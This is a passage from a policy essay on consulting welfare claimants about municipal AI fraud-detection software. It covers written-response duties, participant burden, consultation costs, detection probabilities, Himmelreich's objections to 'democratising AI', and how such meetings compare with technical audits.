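The most important part of the plan costs almost nothing. Before the first meeting, the city council would pass a resolution requiring the office to answer every concern in writing within 30 days. The office would have to say what it will change, or why it won't change anything, or what it will measure and by when. The note-taker's record would go straight to the council once participants had checked it, and the office could not sign a contract until the council had read both documents. Some answers might look like this:

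| What a participant said | The office's written answer |
|---|---|
| "They held my payment for two months." | We will pay a provisional benefit after 14 days and publish the number of longer delays. |
| "My hours change, so I always look suspicious." | We will test 200 past applications from people with irregular work before launch and publish the results. |
| "Don't buy it." | The council will vote on this, after comparing the software with hiring more staff. |

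The last row prevents an official from rewording a refusal as "concerns about trust". It doesn't give participants a veto, since an elected council still decides. But if the office failed to answer, participants could complain to an ombudsman that it had broken the council's resolution, an option Amsterdam's Participation Council didn't have.

### Burden and scale

Critics can fairly object that such a plan asks poor people to spend their time fixing the government's software. Forty people attending for four and a half hours each would give 180 hours, not counting travel. Payment helps, but a single mother, for example, would still lose her evening. If ten departments adopted similar plans, the same few charities would get ten requests.

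Mistakes take up people's time too. If the software wrongly flagged 500 families and each spent six hours collecting papers, they would lose 3,000 hours in total. The meetings take 180 hours, so they would save as much time as they take if they prevented 30 of those checks. If the office ignores what it hears, the meetings only add to the time people lose, which is a good reason to settle the duty to respond before inviting anyone. Departments could also share sessions and read old complaints first, so that they don't ask people to repeat themselves. They could offer participants something in return, as residents in one of AIMLab's projects wanted workshops on using AI in addition to evaluating a system for the city.

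Consulting people about every system is harder. Krafft and colleagues point out that a local government may use many hundreds of kinds of hardware, software and datasets. At €36,400 each, consultations on 200 systems would cost more than €7 million. A city would have to reserve the full process for systems that can seriously harm people, and it would choose those systems before hearing from the people affected, as Canadian departments do when they set an impact level. Letting residents nominate a system for fuller assessment would correct some of the city's wrong choices.

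A small group of people affected by one system can be enough to reveal a harm, because only one of them needs to report it. If a harm affects one wrongly flagged family in ten, a random group of ten such families has a 65% chance of including at least one affected family, and a random group of 40 has a 99% chance. If the harm affects one family in 100, a group of 40 has only a 33% chance. Small meetings therefore tend to find common harms but miss rare ones, unless the office seeks out the people likely to suffer them. They also can't measure how common any harm is.

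### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this demand is weakly justified because the use of AI does not always need the kind of legitimacy that participation supplies. He also argues that it duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and has its own moral blind spots. He doubts that it is the right kind of response to the injustices that motivate it, and would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

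The first argument is much stronger for a tarot chatbot than for fraud software. Nobody has to use Zenith, while a welfare office exercises the state's power over people who can't go elsewhere. Duplication is a good argument against giving every algorithm its own citizens' board, since cities already have elected councils. But a council can't weigh a harm that nobody has reported to it. Under the plan above, claimants supply evidence and the council decides, which is close to the reform Himmelreich prefers.

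His point about resources also applies to the plan, because people with free evenings will always find it easier to attend. Childcare, payment and anonymous interviews reduce this advantage but don't remove it. The argument is therefore a reason not to treat the 40 participants as if they could vote for all claimants, but a much weaker reason not to ask them what happened when their payments stopped.

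### Would a technical audit find more for less?

An office with €36,400 could instead pay specialists to test the software on thousands of past cases. For some harms, this would clearly be better. No workshop could have measured the police software's false-match rate for Black women or found the pattern in Rotterdam's risk scores. The *Outreach Plan* mentions an American health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness, and suggests that patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions beforehand. They might have if someone had told them that the algorithm used spending this way, but researchers with access to the data were the ones who documented the problem.

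In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) explain that independent audits by researchers, journalists and campaigners usually happen after a system is in use and with little access to its data or model. They criticise the EU's AI Act for giving these auditors no right to that access. A public office can test its own software earlier, as Amsterdam did, but then it chooses what to test. Amsterdam never checked for bias against applicants with children, an omission that a group of single parents might well have raised at a first meeting.

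Audits also measure only what appears in the data. A test of the fraud software could count false flags, but not the rent payments a family missed or the doctor's visits it avoided. Zuzi's developers could have tested thousands of answers for legal accuracy without learning that an abuser might be reading them.

No published study seems to compare the cost of audits and meetings on the same system, so it is unproven that either method finds more harm for less money. A city could test this by giving one team the data and another a budget for meetings, keeping the teams apart, and checking a year later which of the harms that occurred each had predicted. Until then, it makes sense to hold the meetings first, because participants can tell the auditors which groups to compare and what to count.
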